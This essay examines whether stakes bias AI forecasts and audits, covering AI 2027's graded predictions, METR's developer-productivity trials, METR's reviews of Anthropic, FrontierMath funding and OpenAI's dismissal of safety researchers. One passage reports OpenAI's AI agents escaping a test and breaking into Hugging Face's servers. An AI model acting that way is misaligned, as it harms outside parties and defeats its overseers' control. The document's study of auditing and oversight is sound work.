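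The best-known safety forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the project expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The project graded its own predictions, but it chose a harsher way of averaging than giving each one equal weight, which would have produced 75%.

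Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI would match human abilities generally by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of his main predictions on track, two still open and two too early to grade. It judges one clearly wrong, his prediction that freely available models would fade.

The leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. Most of that period is still to come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had an obvious commercial stake when he predicted more specifically that 2026 would bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". Intelligibberish, an anonymous website, marked this "Not yet" in its *AI Prediction Scorecard* before the deadline. The prediction has since come true, with the Riemann proof and OpenAI's own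 solution in September to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Sceptics have changed their minds as well. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026, he was describing a sudden shift in what they could do, according to the blog post *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026). He may have been right both times, since the tools had improved in between.

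Some safety researchers revised their forecasts in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress had been slower than the author had thought plausible. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from Redwood, later forecast faster progress because several models had exceeded expectations. A safety organisation's stake in alarming conclusions was much the same both times, so it can't explain the change in direction.

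### Whether the errors match the stakes

If stakes explained most of the error, people who profit from excitement about AI should have predicted too much progress, and neutral people should have been about right. The tournament doesn't fit this pattern, because superforecasters had little at stake and made the largest errors on AI. The 2025 survey doesn't fit well either, because its worried respondents underestimated most benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue. The *AI 2027* forecasts do fit, because they predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures.

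Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of panel members from industry, computer science, economics and policy, and few of the differences were statistically significant. This is evidence that working in the industry does not greatly change people's forecasts. The agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because all four groups follow the same news and benchmarks.

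Company leaders are the exception, as they predict much faster progress than the median expert. They also speak in public, often to investors, whereas panel members answer a questionnaire. Reporters are also more likely to quote a leader who makes a bold prediction. To separate these explanations, the Institute could ask leaders to answer the panel's questions privately and compare the answers with their speeches.

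Even then, the questions would have to match. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. It corrected the wording after critics noticed, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Superforecasters do have a stake in one question, which is when AI will forecast as well as they do. Good Judgment, the company that promotes their work, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to a summary that made them sound bullish about being overtaken. An AI system has since ranked above superforecasters on prediction-market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One test of whether this stake biased superforecasters would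 be whether they underestimated AI's forecasting more than its mathematics and programming.

### People choose their groups

Comparing groups can mislead because people choose where to work partly based on what they already believe. Suppose that half of 1,000 graduates expect AI to transform the economy within ten years. If 20% of these believers join AI companies, but only 5% of the others do, the companies will hire 100 believers and 25 doubters. Their staff will be 80% believers, compared with 46% of the graduates who work elsewhere. A survey would show the same gap if employees had changed their minds to please their employers, though nobody in this example did.

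Safety groups also attract people who already fear fast progress, and a similar selection may occur among professional sceptics. Adjusting for age or education wouldn't remove this selection effect, because the belief itself led people to join.

Following the same people over time is better than comparing people who have a stake with people who don't. If people's forecasts become more optimistic after they join a company, and the forecasts of people who narrowly missed getting a similar job don't change in the same way, the job probably had some effect. The cause could still be inside information rather than loyalty or pay. Scoring the forecasts would help distinguish these, because good information should make them more accurate and a desire to please the employer should not.

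The Institute's panel can support part of this test because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In two surveys nine months apart, 264 experts and superforecasters used a ten-level scale to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. Changes in group membership can't explain this. If the experts' ratings were higher only because of their stake in AI, we would not expect the superforecasters, who don't have that stake, to move towards them unless they were deferring to the experts.

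### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

People can misjudge how AI has just affected their own work, even when they have little to gain from the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

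| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

Only 16 programmers took part, so the measured time is uncertain, with a range of 102 to 139 minutes. Even the low end of that range is well above the time the programmers thought they had taken. Their impression also didn't match the working times they had recorded themselves.

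The programmers earned $150 an hour and had no AI product to sell. The economists were mostly academics, while the machine learning experts included staff from leading AI companies, yet the two groups made almost the same forecast. METR also gave both groups a small incentive to be accurate, offering up to $50 for a correct forecast. Under its formula, the economists' typical answer would have earned about $18. People can therefore greatly overstate AI's benefits without having a commercial stake.

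The trial was less conclusive about how useful AI was in general. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work on which AI helped most. That wouldn't explain why the programmers misjudged AI's effect on the tasks they did submit.

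### The follow-up

This selection effect was much worse in the next trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

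Suppose AI cuts the time needed for 70 out of 100 equally long tasks by 10%, and for the other 30 by 70%. The overall saving is 28%, but if programmers withhold those 30 tasks from a trial, it will find a saving of only 10%. METR had nothing to gain from this error, which came from the design of its trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates that allowing for the missing tasks and people could raise the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high.

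AI tools had probably begun to save programmers time by early 2026, so the slowdown of 2025 no longer indicates what they can do. The gap between impression and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, including Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. The AI Futures Project told a reader that *AI 2027* had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its first trial.

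In a later article, METR still considers surveys a useful supplement, because they are cheap and can address questions that could not otherwise be studied. Researchers could test whether a stake makes company employees' answers less accurate by giving employees and outside programmers the same survey and timed tasks. If outsiders overstated the time saved by 39 minutes per 100-minute task, as in the first trial, and employees overstated it by 45, the employees' stake could explain at most about 6 minutes of their error, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

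## What independence repairs, and what it leaves

The usual remedy for incentive-driven bias is an outside assessor, but outsiders can still depend on the developer in several ways. Assessors have *independence of money* if their income doesn't come from the developer, and *independence of access* if the developer can't decide what they see. They have *independence of publication* if they can publish without the developer's consent, and *independence of method* if they design their own tests and don't share the developer's data or habits of thought. The first three mostly limit how far the developer's stake can influence the result, and only independence of method protects against errors the developer would make even with nothing to gain.

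### The right to publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the evidence inadequate. It could reach its own conclusions but could not be sure of publishing them, because it had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

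A developer's veto can bias the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose outsiders review 100 risk reports and criticise 30 of them, and the developers block 20 of the critical reviews. Readers will see 80 reviews, ten of them critical, and will conclude that one report in eight is faulty when the true figure is three in ten. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so readers could have asked why if no review had appeared.

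In its early 2026 study of four companies, METR got rid of the companies' veto over the public report and sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left.

The veto still applied in October 2026, when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting under an older arrangement. Anthropic again made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, new terms allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This time, the findings did depend on redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic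 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

METR lost no evidence to redaction under the stricter terms but lost most of its best evidence under the freer ones, probably because it had seen far more private information by November. An assessor who sees no confidential information has nothing to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of interference.

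### Access that the developer can withdraw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the November assessment worked. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic wasn't reacting to an unwelcome finding, because METR had not yet reached one, but it presumably knew roughly what the check would show.

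Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

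These ties are a good reason to check METR's conclusions. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which would be surprising if friendship determined its findings. METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission seems a more serious weakness. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor over a harsh report.

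Better access did not resolve the questions of method. Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Complete freedom to publish would not have narrowed this range.

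### A benchmark paid for by a company it tests

Epoch AI's position with FrontierMath was almost the reverse of METR's, because it depended on OpenAI for money but was free to publish its results. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, but Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the scores. It published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had announced. However, it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement.

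OpenAI's funding also gave it access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 for which Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions. This *holdout set* offers a way to check for training on the answers, which should raise a model's score on the other 250 problems but not on the 50. If the two sets are equally hard and a model can solve about a quarter of each, the standard error of the difference is:

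√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

The scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the holdout set could detect wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage. OpenAI could also still read the 50 questions, and the holdout set wouldn't reveal whether the company had worked out its own answers to them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

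An outside assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to investigate and that METR published its findings in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

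OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) adds in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while Korbak tried to follow them. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received this access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and had reported opening a sensitive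 message by accident. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator the company invited. Investigators could check whether OpenAI had punished similar disclosures to suppliers or business partners as severely. If it had not, ordinary confidentiality would be a weaker explanation for its concern about METR.

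Under either account, employees who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less, so METR can lose some access without any change to its contract. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would help METR whether or not the dismissals were fair.

### Governments and shared staff

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they answer to governments that may want their own country's companies to succeed. CAISI, the American institute, faces this doubt when it assesses Chinese models. Institutes in several countries could check for this bias by testing the same American and Chinese models in the same way. Suppose the American institute finds that the American models lead by 10 points, and the others find an average lead of 6. As with the AI judges, strictness toward all models cancels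 out, so the extra 4 points would need another explanation, possibly national interest.

Public funding doesn't guarantee a separate method either. Wang had led a team at the UK's AISI before returning to OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. METR is partnering with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for advanced AI. These connections spread scarce skills, but a developer, a government institute and a non-profit may also learn the same habits from the same people.

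### Matching remedies to causes

| Measure | What it can reduce or reveal | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish without consent | The developer's power to suppress bad findings | Faults in the tests |
| Pooled or public funding | Dependence on one client | The interests of the industry or government that pays |
| Random assignment of auditors | The developer's choice of a lenient auditor | Errors that all the auditors share |
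| Disclosure of every run | Selective reporting | Tests that nobody ran |
| Different test designs | Errors peculiar to one method | Each tester's own stake |
| Both parties run both scaffolds | How much of a gap comes from the scaffold | Doubt about which scaffold is more accurate |
| Adversarial collaboration | Disputes about the method | Errors that both sides share |
| Registration of tests in advance | Selection among results | A weak test |

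Assigning auditors at random corrects the bias that comes from developers choosing their own auditors, but not the bias that comes from a flawed test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help 10% of the time, and five honest auditors would estimate that rate at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. A developer that chooses its auditor can get 6%, while random assignment gives 10% on average. Now suppose all five use a test that misses half of the dangerous help, so their estimates fall to 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. Random assignment still stops the developer from choosing the lowest estimate, but the average is only 5%.

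Pooled funding has a similar limit. If all developers paid into one fund and a separate body chose the auditors, no auditor would lose income by displeasing one company. The industry as a whole might still prefer lenient auditors, so the body would need protection from its funders. Chile similarly gave independent panels control of key budget assumptions, but that didn't ensure that the panels' economic models were right.

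In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. METR and Anthropic could do this for their dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration depends heavily on the choice of analysis, so the two could agree on one analysis, and on how to separate AI's contribution from other causes, before seeing the next six months of data. Neither side could then choose the analysis that suited it. They might still agree on a bad measure, so it would help to include someone who doubts that benchmark scores reflect useful ability at all.

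Registration would require a developer to record, before testing begins, the model version, the scaffold, the number of runs and the rule for calculating the final score. A company that ran its test five times could no longer publish only the lowest rate of dangerous answers. But testers often need to experiment to get a model's best performance, and a rigid plan could commit them to a setup that understates what the model can do. They could avoid this by experimenting on one set of questions, then registering the best setup and testing it once on a new set.

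### What reformers propose and what laws require

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more private information and assess the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

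The levels mainly address the developer's stake, since auditors at each higher level need to trust the developer less. They do less about sincere mistakes in how to measure a risk. The proposal addresses method separately by asking auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of checking only those the company has chosen. It would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work from such a system, so readers should judge the proposal by its arguments and not by its number of contributors.

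Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028. A fixed timetable reduces selection, because a company can't ask for an audit only when it expects a good result. But it doesn't by itself improve the tests or remove an auditor's reason to please a client who can hire someone else next year.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models that pose the greatest risks. It allows exceptions, for example when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Outside testing addresses bias from the developer's incentives, and it can also address methodological bias if the evaluators bring their own tests.

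### Cost and delay

METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks of staff time. At that rate, assessing ten developers once a year would occupy about six people, not counting the developers' own employees. Large companies can afford that labour, but delay may be a bigger problem. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report gave a verdict on the models as of a date in July, but METR published it 16 weeks after that date. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and treating a finding as expired once its main assumptions stop being true.

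### Security and secrecy

Every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Developers could reduce the risk by letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

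Secrecy protects the developer's information but leaves fewer people able to find mistakes in the auditor's method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She argues that outsiders can't develop proper standards if they can't see the evidence. Her objection applies more to judgements of overall risk than to simple facts. Without a mature science, an auditor can still discover that a safety filter has been off for 11 months, but can't say how much danger remains when the filter is on.

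### Scarce expertise

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. A compulsory wait before moving between AI companies and auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but make the shortage worse. Training more auditors inside AI companies would ease the shortage, but those auditors would pick up the companies' blind spots. Brundage and colleagues recommend teams from several organisations, which could pair people who understand AI models with specialists in fields such as security and governance. Anthropic has already engaged METR along with SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Such a mixture is more likely to bring new methods than a second team with METR's background.

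### Auditors who compete by being lenient

If developers choose and pay their auditors, strict auditors may lose business. Even if no auditor lowers its standards, the lenient ones will grow and train more newcomers, much as drug companies' money spread a method that favoured their drugs in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Assigning auditors to developers at random would remove the reward for leniency. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

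That body could test auditors by planting faults. With a developer's cooperation, it could hide 100 faults in ordinary paid audits and another 100, about as hard to find, in exercises where the auditors work for the regulator. If the auditors found 90 in the exercises but only 50 in the paid audits, their wish to please clients would be a likely cause of the difference. If they found 50 in both, changing who pays would probably not help, and they would need better tests.
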